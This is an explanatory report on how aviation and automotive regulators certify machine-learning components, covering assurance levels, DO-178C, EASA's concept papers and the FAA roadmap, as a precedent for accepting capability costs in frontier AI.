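# Machine learning certification in aviation and automotive as precedent for accepting capability costs

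## How aircraft and cars are approved, and what a capability cost is

Before an aircraft or road vehicle goes into service, certification establishes that it meets the safety rules of the place where it will operate. These rules were developed for metal parts, electronics and hand-written software. Manufacturers now also want to use learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples are a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image and one that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake. Regulators in both industries have had to decide which learned components to allow, for which jobs and on what evidence.

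*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws lessons from aviation certification for the documents that govern AI systems. A related argument is that safety-critical industries already give up performance in exchange for guarantees, so developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) could reasonably face the same demand. Here, a guarantee is a justified claim about how a component will behave over a stated set of conditions, and a capability cost is whatever a manufacturer gives up to meet the requirement behind that claim.

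### Severity, tolerable rates and assurance levels

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the EU. The central rule on systems for large American aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply with it.

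The applicant first lists failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft that one or more failures could cause, and assigns each to one of five classes by the severity of its effects. The class determines how often the condition is allowed to occur. For software and complex electronics, it also determines the assurance level, which is how rigorous the authority requires the development work to be.

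| Class of failure condition | Effect | Tolerable average rate per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few others | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
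| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing an overall accident limit among individual failure conditions. Older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, started from the historical record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the rest of the calculation. Designers aim for less than one accident per ten million hours from all systems together. They assume a round figure of about a hundred potentially fatal failure conditions in a large aircraft, rather than counting them, and divide the limit equally, which leaves one per billion hours for each.

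The FAA treats the rates as guidelines, and meeting them on paper provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. A separate rule requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. With narrow exceptions, an applicant cannot satisfy this rule by arguing that such a failure is too unlikely to matter.

Rates like these suit parts that wear out, such as pumps and circuit boards, which fail more or less at random and whose makers can count the failures. A mistake in software, by contrast, is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever certain inputs arrive. Engineers used to catch such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA still accepts this for simple equipment, but a complex system has too many states to test them all. For complex systems, the agency instead accepts development assurance, which is disciplined work to prevent, find and correct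 errors, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

Software gets a development assurance level (DAL) rather than a failure rate. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Nobody has shown, or has to show, that a Level A program fails less than once in a billion hours, because the case for it rests on how it was developed. The level for a single hardware or software item is called an item development assurance level (IDAL), and it can be lower than the level for the whole function if an independent item provides a backup.

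### How conventional software earns its level

For this purpose, regulators accept DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The document sets objectives and leaves the methods largely to the applicant. Level A software has 71 objectives, Level B 69, Level C 62, Level D 26 and Level E none. Someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of the Level A objectives.

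The objectives follow a chain from system requirements to high-level software requirements, and then to low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Programmers write source code from the low-level requirements, and a compiler turns it into the program that runs on the aircraft. For a cabin-pressure warning, the high-level requirement might be that the crew gets an alert when cabin altitude passes a set limit. A low-level requirement would then give the sensor threshold and the number of successive readings that trigger the alert, and perhaps six lines of code would implement it. Developers record the links in both directions, so a reviewer can trace a requirement to its code and tests, trace any line of code back to the reason it exists, and spot code that has no such reason.

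Testing then has to cover both the requirements and the structure of the code. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level B also requires them to produce every outcome of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision of the form "if A and B", three tests are enough: both true, only A true, and only B true. NASA also wants MC/DC for its safety-critical software, reasoning that it catches errors in decision logic. Gaps in coverage point to missing tests, missing requirements, or code that no requirement calls for.

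In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018), at NASA's Langley centre, tried to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. For Level D it comes down to two claims, that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and that the finished program satisfies them. They found no explanation in DO-178C or its companion volume of why meeting the listed objectives is enough to support either claim, so they could only state that it is. This is a problem for anyone who cites aviation as an example of hard guarantees. Confidence in the process presumably rests more on decades of service than on a written theory of why it works.

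### Why a trained network breaks the chain

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, checked which DO-178C objectives a neural network could meet. They considered only a frozen model, whose parameters do not change after approval.

Traceability fails because a network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that a training algorithm adjusts, and nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement. Full structural coverage is easy to achieve and shows almost nothing about how the network behaves, because the code that runs it is a short routine of multiplications and additions with almost no branches. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier result in which one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage. Developers also cannot treat the weights as configuration data, a category that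 DO-178C allows, because they would then have to verify every behaviour that the data produce.

Their workaround is to train the network at system level and hand the finished network to the software team as if it were a set of low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the gaps don't matter there. This is a fair reading of the standard, though it works because Level D requires so little. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the approach to Level C, where those objectives apply. It meets several of them by running the network on test data, but excludes structural coverage as unrepresentative.

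As Pai explains, a frozen model gives the same response to the same input every time, right or wrong. The difficulty is that engineers can't tell which untested inputs will give the wrong response. Some accounts misidentify this difficulty. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes earlier aviation research as saying that the link between requirements and implementation becomes "statistical rather than deterministic". That is right, but the paper also treats the network's output as non-deterministic, which is wrong for a frozen model.

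The institutions broadly agree with the diagnosis. The joint committee of SAE (an engineering standards body) and EUROCAE began by reviewing whether existing standards suit machine learning, and SAE International published the review as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* says that existing development assurance does not fit learning processes, and for now it excludes learned components from items at Levels A and B.

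### Cars: a different scale and a different gatekeeper

ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses a scale called the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). According to *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide from the software vendor Jama Software, the level depends on the severity of the possible harm, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters) and controllability (whether the driver or someone else can still avert the harm). Aviation considers only severity. A fault in a lane-keeping aid can get a lower ASIL because an attentive driver will steer back, but that allowance doesn't apply to an automated car with no driver. No official table converts a DAL into an ASIL, and a component with one needs new evidence to get the other.

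The industries also differ in who decides that a design meets the rules. An aviation authority must approve an aircraft design before the manufacturer can deliver aircraft for service. Europe has a similar system for cars, called type approval. The manufacturer submits a vehicle design to a national authority, the authority or its test house checks the design against the regulations, and the other member states recognise the result. Under self-certification in the United States, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve it in advance. NHTSA tests some vehicles after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls.

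When no rule mentions a function, such as a new form of automated steering, a European manufacturer generally has to wait for a rule or seek an exemption, while an American manufacturer can usually sell the function and take responsibility for it afterward.

### Proof, statistics and process

The word "guarantee" covers claims of very different strength.

A mathematical proof shows that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. It covers only the property that someone has written down. Engineers can prove that a controller never commands more than a certain bank angle, but they have no formula for "the image contains a runway", so they can't write a similar proof for runway detection.

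A statistical bound comes from a sample. After enough tests, an engineer can state with a given confidence that the failure rate is below some value, provided that conditions in service resemble those in the tests. Individual failures can still occur, and the bound does not predict where.

A controlled development process provides evidence that competent people followed prescribed steps and that others checked their work. It does not produce a mathematical proof or a failure rate.

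Aviation approval usually relies on the development process for software and on failure statistics for hardware, and safety engineers combine the two in one assessment of the aircraft. A supplement to DO-178C also sets out how formal methods, including proof, can earn certification credit. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, similarly relies on process for software and sets numerical targets for random hardware faults. Type approval adds tests witnessed by an authority, usually of a limited number of prescribed manoeuvres. Self-certification relies on the manufacturer's own tests and, after sale, on crash and defect data.

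Pai expects regulators to depart from this division for learned components by requiring both a DAL for the development process and a numerical limit on failures. Conventional software has never had to meet such a limit. Whether anyone can show that a component meets the limit depends on how low it is.

### How much testing a rate requires

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, with each hour independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). This chance is 5% when λ = 2.996/n, and lower for any higher rate. So, as a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n hours without a failure is about 3/n.

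For a catastrophic failure condition, which is limited to one in a billion per hour, the rule gives three billion failure-free hours. That would take one aircraft about 342,000 years of continuous flight, or a thousand aircraft about 342 years. For a major failure condition, which is limited to one in 100,000 per hour, the rule gives 300,000 hours, which a hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would complete in one year.

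Even these totals understate the testing a system is likely to need. A single failure during the run raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Strictly speaking, any change to the system, including retraining, restarts the count. A system whose true failure rate equals the limit has only a one-in-twenty chance of passing, and the rate must be a tenth of the limit for the chance of a failure-free run to reach about three in four.

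Safety is easier to demonstrate by testing on roads than in the air because fatal accidents are more frequent there. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives an American death rate of 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026. A fleet that drove about 294 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death would show, with 95% confidence, a death rate no worse than the national one. At the full-year 2025 rate of 1.10, reported in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), the distance would be 273 million miles. (Some crashes kill more than one person, so a test that counted fatal crashes would need slightly more miles.) A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take just under six years to reach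 294 million. That is expensive but possible, whereas no test programme will produce three billion flight hours, which is a large part of why aviation turned to process-based approval.

Designers can lower the reliability required of each part by making a catastrophe depend on more than one failure. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures. If there is at most a one-in-1,000 chance that the first has already happened unnoticed, the second may occur as often as once in a million hours, and the combination still meets the limit of one in a billion per hour. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the two failures are independent.

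Pai applies similar reasoning inside a single learned component. The component uses a camera and a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and it alerts the crew if they are about to pass one. The pilots are still the main safeguard, so a failure counts as minor, and the component's share of the safety target is no more than two missed signs per 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines twelve images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability p, the probability of failure is the sum of C(12,i) · p^i · (1−p)^(12−i) for i from 7 to 12. The sum reaches the target at p ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten therefore gives a component that misses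 about one sign in 20,000.

The testing burden is modest too. Pai calculates it with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. The test needs n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent images from a representative source, where ε is the tolerated gap and δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, n is 26,393.

Both results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Twelve views of one sign through the same wet lens share many of the conditions that could cause a miss. Pai defends the assumption, but if whatever hides the sign in one frame tends to hide it in all twelve, the miss rate rises from one in 20,000 back towards one in ten.

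### Four ways of paying

The most obvious capability cost is lower accuracy. If the maker of the sign detector has to limit false alerts, it might require nine confirmations out of twelve instead of six. This stricter rule would reduce false alerts but increase missed signs to about one in 39, on the same assumptions, even though the network itself is unchanged.

A manufacturer can also accept a narrower operating range. Engineers call the conditions under which a component is designed to work its operational design domain (ODD). The twelve-image window in Pai's example is based on a taxi speed of at most 30 knots and detection from no more than 85 metres away. An aircraft that taxis faster is outside the domain, so the figures no longer apply, even if the network would perform well there.

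A manufacturer can also give up capability by omitting a function or building it without machine learning. The sign detector, for example, could also brake the aircraft by itself, but a manufacturer might offer only the alert so that a failure would have minor consequences. According to EASA, the safety standards already push some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules. The resulting loss of capability depends on the task. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) argue that for some applications, neural networks perform better than any software written line by line can. They worked at Xwing, a company with an interest in getting such networks approved, but few engineers would disagree about tasks like recognising objects in images.

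Finally, certification causes delay and expense. RTCA and EUROCAE set up the committee for DO-178C in December 2004, and regulators recognised the standard in 2013. Holloway and Graydon describe DO-178C as an update rather than a substantial revision. A manufacturer whose product needs an entirely new standard may wait longer, and has to pay its engineers in the meantime.

All four capability costs are measured against what the manufacturer would otherwise have deployed, which is often hard to establish. If a network never worked at night, a regulator that limits it to daytime use has not reduced its capability. Similarly, a company may choose hand-written software because training data are scarce or because the older method works just as well, and in either case it has given up no capability to get its guarantee.

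## Which learned components aviation regulators will consider

EASA has published explicit limits on the learned components it will consider, whereas the FAA mostly decides case by case. EASA's limits are in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. This guidance gives applicants objectives to work towards until formal rules exist, though EASA warns that meeting them does not guarantee approval. The agency can still apply the objectives to a particular project through a certification review item, a document that records how the applicant will handle a question the existing rules don't settle. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA has already done this with several manufacturers and suppliers.

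### What Issue 02 excludes

Supervised learning, the most established method, adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. EASA will initially accept supervised components only if they contain no items at item development assurance level (IDAL) A or B, the levels normally assigned when a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It sets a similar limit for air traffic control equipment, which is rated on different scales. A designer therefore can't make a neural network the sole source of guidance for an automatic landing in fog, where a wrong output could send the aircraft into the ground. The same network could still help a pilot who can see the runway, if the safety assessment rates the consequences of an error no higher than major.

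EASA says it has little operational experience with its guidance. It also says it lacks a means of compliance (an accepted method for showing that an applicant has met an objective) for some of the harder objectives at the top levels. Neither reason is a finding that neural networks make too many mistakes. EASA would turn down even a network that was reliable enough for Level A, because its maker would have no accepted way to show that it was.

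An unsupervised learning algorithm looks for structure in unlabelled data. An engine monitor, for example, might learn what normal vibration looks like and flag anything unusual. EASA accepts such components only at IDAL D, so the monitor could not perform a function whose failure would significantly reduce safety margins. The agency considers the means of compliance even less mature for these components, and gives the example of generalisation bounds, which limit how far a model's performance on new data can fall short of its performance in development. A designer can sometimes reach a higher level by labelling the data and switching to supervised learning, but labelling costs money, and there may be too few examples of rare faults to label.

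Issue 02 leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for good outcomes. This method suits control and planning problems where engineers can score a result but can't label the right action at each moment. Without it, a designer can still train a network to copy an existing controller or a human pilot, but the copy usually won't outperform the original. EASA raises no technical objection to reinforcement learning and defers it to the next issue.

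A model must also be frozen when EASA approves it. This rules out a component that keeps learning in service, such as one that adjusts to an individual engine as it wears. The manufacturer can get some of the same benefit by collecting data, retraining the model and submitting the new version, so the loss is mostly time and money. Issue 02 gives no reason for this limit, but EASA later explained it to the aviation training publisher Halldale. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency wants every update to go through a controlled, documented process, with monitoring in service to catch any decline in performance. Any change to the weights would also invalidate the test results behind the approval.

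Designers commonly ease the requirements on an item by lowering its assurance level when an independent item backs it up. EASA does not allow this for items within an "AI/ML constituent", its term for a learned item grouped with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. If the constituent needs level C, the designer can't develop the network to level D and rely on a conventional check of its output to make up the difference. EASA plans to revisit this restriction once it has more experience.

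Bezzecchi and colleagues read the rule broadly, to mean that a learned component gets no credit for being part of a larger system. EASA's wording refers only to items inside the constituent, so it is not entirely clear whether a conventional backup outside it can lower the level of the whole constituent. If it can, a network could contribute to a function whose failure would be hazardous; otherwise, designers have no architectural way around the ceiling.

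### Who decides and who can override

EASA also classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. Issue 02 has three main levels, and EASA's (2026) summary for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities lists a Level 0 below them.

| AI level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: background information | Output has no link to a decision | Nobody | Does not arise |
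| 1A: human augmentation | Human | Human | Human can disregard the output |
| 1B: help with choosing a decision or action | Human, with the system's support | Human | Human can disregard the output |
| 2A: cooperation | Human, or the system under human direction | Human or system, with tasks divided in advance | Human, at any time |
| 2B: collaboration | Human, or the system under human oversight | Human or system, with tasks redivided as they go | Human, at any time |
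| 3A: supervised automation | System | System | Human, monitoring remotely |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | System | System | Nobody |

EASA gives a descent as an example of Level 2B. The system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. The pilot can take back control of the throttles.

AI levels describe how much authority a component has, while assurance levels describe how bad a failure could be, so a component can be acceptable on one scale and not on the other. A Level 1 system only advises the crew, but the limit on assurance levels would still rule it out if its advice could lead them into a catastrophe before they noticed the error.

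Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper covers AI Levels 1 and 2, where the human user remains accountable for the operation and existing arrangements for responsibility still apply. At Level 3 the system has full authority, and EASA thought in 2024 that guidance would have to address how this affects accountability. Designers therefore have to give up any function in which a learned component would decide and act without close human supervision, such as flying an air taxi with nobody on board and only a person monitoring it remotely.

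This exclusion may have had little effect in 2024. EASA based its levels on companies' own plans, and most companies intended to start with assistance, then move to teaming and finally to autonomy. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. A company loses nothing from the exclusion if it would have had no Level 3 product to submit anyway, but some companies may have no such product because they knew EASA would not consider it.

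### From guidance towards rules

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, obliges EASA to add the Act's requirements for high-risk AI to aviation rules. EASA responded in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and the public had three months to comment.

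NPA 2025-07 is a generic framework that covers assurance, human factors and ethics without tying its requirements to particular kinds of equipment. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write those requirements into the rules for each part of aviation. In its terms of reference for the task, EASA lists regulations on pilot licensing, air traffic control, drone airspace and aerodromes, as well as the certification specifications for aircraft. Manufacturers need the second proposal to know exactly which requirements their own products must meet.

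On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The additions include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 (EASA, 2026). A symbolic system uses a reasoning engine that infers conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. People can read that store, but because the engine infers the conclusions, developers can't trace every one to a line of code as they can with ordinary software.

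*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. A person can intervene remotely when the system raises an alert, or an independent oversight system can take over monitoring. The draft covers large language models, including off-the-shelf ones, under strict limits on criticality. It excludes artificial general intelligence, which EASA places beyond what "can presently be certified". Developers could run a system in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data, which would help address the lack of operational experience, one of EASA's reasons for the ceiling.

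EASA has probably not changed its limit on how critical a learned component may be. Its announcement of Issue 03 mentions no change, and the agency told Halldale that its proposed rules begin by limiting how critical AI systems may be. The joint standard that SAE and EUROCAE are writing, ED-324/ARP6983, has the same restriction. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only IDAL C and D, because the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA's guidance therefore now covers more kinds of learning and systems with more authority, but apparently not components whose failure could do more harm. The proposed rules also still exclude learning in service.

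EASA does not appear to have adopted a final rule either. Its summary of recent work for the September conference includes NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03, but not the second proposal or a final rule. EASA's web page for the concept paper also lists Issue 03 as a proposal. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the regulator was moving towards requirements for individual domains.

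### Credit for making flying safer

Engineers assessing the safety of new equipment traditionally consider the harm it could do by failing and give no credit for the accidents it could prevent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 would change this for AI through a "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably made operations safer overall, a dedicated EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one step. The board could not do this for the most catastrophic failure conditions or lower the level below a set minimum.

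EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* policy (2021), which is not specific to AI, covers certain single-engine aeroplanes and small helicopters. A review of ten years of European helicopter accidents had found that most involved small helicopters, and that better situational awareness or automatic stabilisation would have helped their pilots. Suitable equipment existed, but the cost of showing that it complied with the rules discouraged its installation.

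To qualify, the equipment must address a safety concern that EASA has identified in its annual safety review or the European safety plan. It must not extend what the aircraft can do, for example by letting an aircraft limited to good visibility fly on instruments. The applicant must also seek approval through either a major change to an existing design or a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to such a design.

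The applicant still does the usual hazard assessment, and neither the severity of a failure nor its tolerable rate changes. Only the DAL can drop, and only by one level, such as from B to C. EASA concedes that weighing the benefits against the risks is "somewhat subjective", so a board decides each case and can refuse. It will not accept DAL D for a catastrophic failure condition, and it may impose extra conditions when DAL D covers a hazardous one. It also looks out for applicants benefiting twice from the same credit, which could happen if a drop from C to D made a lighter verification method available.

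The one-step limit, the board and the special treatment of catastrophic failures all match the essay's account of Issue 03. The essay does not specify whether the AI version would also apply only to small aircraft or only to safety concerns that EASA has already identified. The AI version's conditions are therefore less certain than those of the 2021 policy, and without those two restrictions it would apply much more broadly.

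The order in which EASA applied the credit and the ceiling would also matter. Suppose the hazard assessment puts a network that warns pilots of high ground at level B. If EASA applied the credit first, the network would drop to level C and become eligible. If it applied the ceiling first, the network would remain ineligible, and the credit would only make already eligible components cheaper to approve. Either way, EASA would be softening its earlier refusal to lower assurance levels.

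The 2021 policy complicates the claim that aviation accepts capability costs in return for guarantees. EASA relaxed an assurance requirement because the cost of meeting it was keeping useful safety equipment out of aircraft. It would accept less assurance about one piece of equipment if flying as a whole became safer. The policy is narrow, though, and largely keeps the strictest protection, which is against catastrophic failures.

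### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles for bringing AI into aircraft. The agency intends to use existing aviation requirements except where they prove inadequate. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays under its designer's control, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation, and plans separate methods for assuring each. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first approvals will be for learned AI only, starting with less critical functions such as DAL D advice to pilots.

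Much like European applicants, American ones therefore start with a frozen model in a modest role, but they find out what the regulator will accept in a different way. The FAA settles new questions through issue papers, in which it agrees with an applicant on how one project will show compliance. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. An applicant with a more ambitious design can open the discussion, but may spend a lot of money before learning whether the FAA will accept it. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market. EASA's published ceiling excludes more designs at the outset, but companies can see early which ones are not worth paying for.

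The FAA also wants to gain experience where fewer people are at risk. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's plan to learn from experimental aircraft and small drones, without demanding the assurance a scheduled airliner would need. A developer that takes this route can keep the component's full capability but gives up the airline market for now.

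The agencies also describe responsibility differently. EASA writes of human-AI teams, in which the human user remains accountable at Level 2 even when the system acts. The FAA rejects such language and insists that AI cannot be a copilot. In its view, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer as automation takes over work from people. A manufacturer that gives a learned component more authority in the United States should therefore expect to answer for more of that component's behavior.

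The FAA has an easier approval route for optional safety equipment, known as NORSEE (non-required safety enhancing equipment), which predates the roadmap and is not specific to AI. Flying's *New FAA Policy Encourages the Use of Safety Equipment* describes it as a simpler and cheaper way to approve such equipment for general aviation (roughly, private and other non-airline flying). The policy covers traffic and terrain warnings, attitude indicators and autopilots, among other systems.

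EASA considers its net safety benefit policy similar in aim to NORSEE, but the two differ in scope and procedure. EASA's policy covers both required and optional equipment, but not minor changes, and an applicant must argue for a reduction in the DAL. Both policies are based on the judgement that too much assurance work can make flying less safe by making useful equipment too expensive for small aircraft. Neither is a precedent for reducing assurance requirements for airliners.

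### Objections from pilots and manufacturers

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits than EASA proposes. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against any framework that could seem to give AI even limited operational authority. That position is hard to reconcile with Level 2, where the system can select and carry out actions under human oversight.

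The association also considers "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. It worries that a system outside its ODD may stop giving answers or fabricate them without alerting the user. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports on a joint position paper in which the association and the international pilots' federation IFALPA also insist on human control. The concern about unannounced failures is valid even though pilots' bodies have an interest in keeping pilots in charge. A pilot who can override a system at any time may still act too late if nothing signals that its output is wrong.

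EASA's statements in the same Halldale article address part of the association's fears, though they are not direct replies to it. The agency points to its initial limits on criticality, its ban on learning in service and its requirement that operators understand a system's limitations and be able to intervene. In its September summary, EASA adds that having a human "in the loop" is not enough without suitable training, alerts and a workable way to override the system and recover.

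These safeguards don't settle the disagreement over authority, which Issue 03 widens by including Level 3. They also don't meet a strict demand that people be able to follow a system's decision-making. Taken literally, that demand would exclude most neural networks at any assurance level, because nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement. The pilots are in effect asking for a larger capability cost than the regulator is willing to impose.

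Manufacturers are more worried about having to satisfy two regulators. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that without a common process, companies would have to duplicate their certification work, and the extra cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. All three work for companies that would bear this cost, and they give no figures for it. They want both agencies to accept the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, as they do with DO-178C, and to recognise each other's findings under the existing US-EU safety agreement. The agencies have pledged to make full use of that agreement to reduce duplicated work.

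Both agencies have reservations about the joint standard. EASA doubts it will be ready in time for the rules the AI Act requires, while the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the committee expected to publish the standard in mid-2026. By June, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of the year as the planned date. A company may therefore have to make its case to each regulator separately, even for a frozen, low-criticality adviser that both would consider.

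## The evidence required for a trained model in aviation

A learned component that falls within EASA's limits still needs evidence that it works. EASA calls the planned activities that produce this evidence learning assurance. Issue 02 sets them out as objectives, most paired with a method the agency expects to accept. These objectives are still guidance. Ryan reported in September that EASA had yet to answer the comments it had collected by March on its proposed rules, NPA 2025-07.

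Conventional development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of each level of the design. EASA adds a second V for learning, making a W. The applicant works down from requirements to data and training, up through verification of the trained model, down again to build the version that will run on the aircraft, and up through a second round of verification. Developers often return to earlier steps, because a disappointing test result usually means more work on the data.

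### Choosing the conditions and the data

The applicant starts with requirements for the AI/ML constituent. These cover its function, performance and security, and the detection of inputs unlike those the model was designed for.

The applicant next defines the ODD as a list of parameters, each with a range. EASA separates the constituent's ODD from the operational domain of the whole system. Altitude and weather might appear in both, while image brightness and camera blur matter only to the constituent. The ODD can be narrower than the system's domain, and EASA expressly lets the applicant limit it to conditions in which the model meets its requirements, for instance by requiring better weather. The applicant then gives up operating range to make the evidence easier to produce, and the pilot or conventional equipment must handle the excluded conditions.

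EASA doesn't prescribe a way to list the operating conditions that define a system's operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a hierarchy of attributes and a standard table format for this. For a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress data, the method produced a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same application. A single list for all of aviation is infeasible, according to the paper, so each applicant needs its own. If the engineers overlook a condition that affects safety, they probably won't collect data on it either.

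The applicant sets requirements for the data's accuracy, resolution, labelling and traceability to the original source, then collects, cleans and labels the examples and divides them into three sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose between candidate models, and the test set to measure the chosen model's performance. For safety-related components, the test set must share no data with the other two, though EASA may tolerate some overlap when criticality is low. EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic examples where real ones are hard to get, such as flight at the aircraft's performance limits.

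A complete data set covers the whole ODD, and a representative one contains each condition about as often as it will occur in service. One way to check completeness is to divide every parameter's range into intervals and count the examples in each combination. Eight parameters with ten intervals each give 100 million combinations, most of which would contain no examples. Completeness is even harder to check for images because, as EASA concedes, nobody can codify every background a camera might capture.

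EASA looked to a European research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), for practical methods. According to EASA's *First public deliverable for Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project*, the interim report ran to 260 pages and offered a first version of a framework for most of the W-shaped process. Issue 02 draws on several of its techniques:

- Principal component analysis squeezes the data into two or three dimensions, so that engineers can look for clusters and empty regions on a plot.
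- An entropy measure picks out parts of the data that are so complex that the set probably contains too few examples of them.
- A similarity analysis compares data sets with each other, for example to see whether the test set resembles the training set.

MLEAP concluded that assessors have to evaluate completeness case by case, using several methods, and that most cases take extensive expert work and judgement. The evidence for completeness is therefore mostly a record of careful work by qualified people, much like the evidence for conventional software. According to Issue 02, the final report was expected to add criteria for when to use each method. EASA's September 2026 summary describes the topics MLEAP studied, which also include generalisation and robustness, as central to making AI assurance practicable.

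### What a generalisation bound can guarantee

A model that does well on its training data may do worse on other data. EASA therefore asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which put a limit on the gap between the error rates in development and in operation. This limit has a small probability, δ, of not holding.

Issue 02 gives a bound that descends from work by the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971:

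gap < √[ (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples for which models of that type could produce every possible set of yes-or-no labels. A linear rule with nine inputs has a VC dimension of 10. For common kinds of neural network, the figure is at least of the order of the number of weights, so a million is modest for a network that processes images. With δ set at 0.001, the formula gives these results:

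| VC dimension | Training examples | Largest gap in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million | 55 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 8.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 84 billion | 1.2 |

The bound is useful for the linear rule but worthless for the million-dimensional network trained on ten million images, because it allows the network to be wrong more than half the time in service even if it made no mistakes in training. EASA says more generally that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data.

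Trained networks usually generalise much better than the formula guarantees, because it has to hold for every model of the given type, including ones that merely memorise their training data, and for every possible distribution of inputs. But their usual performance isn't enough for a regulator that asks for a bound.

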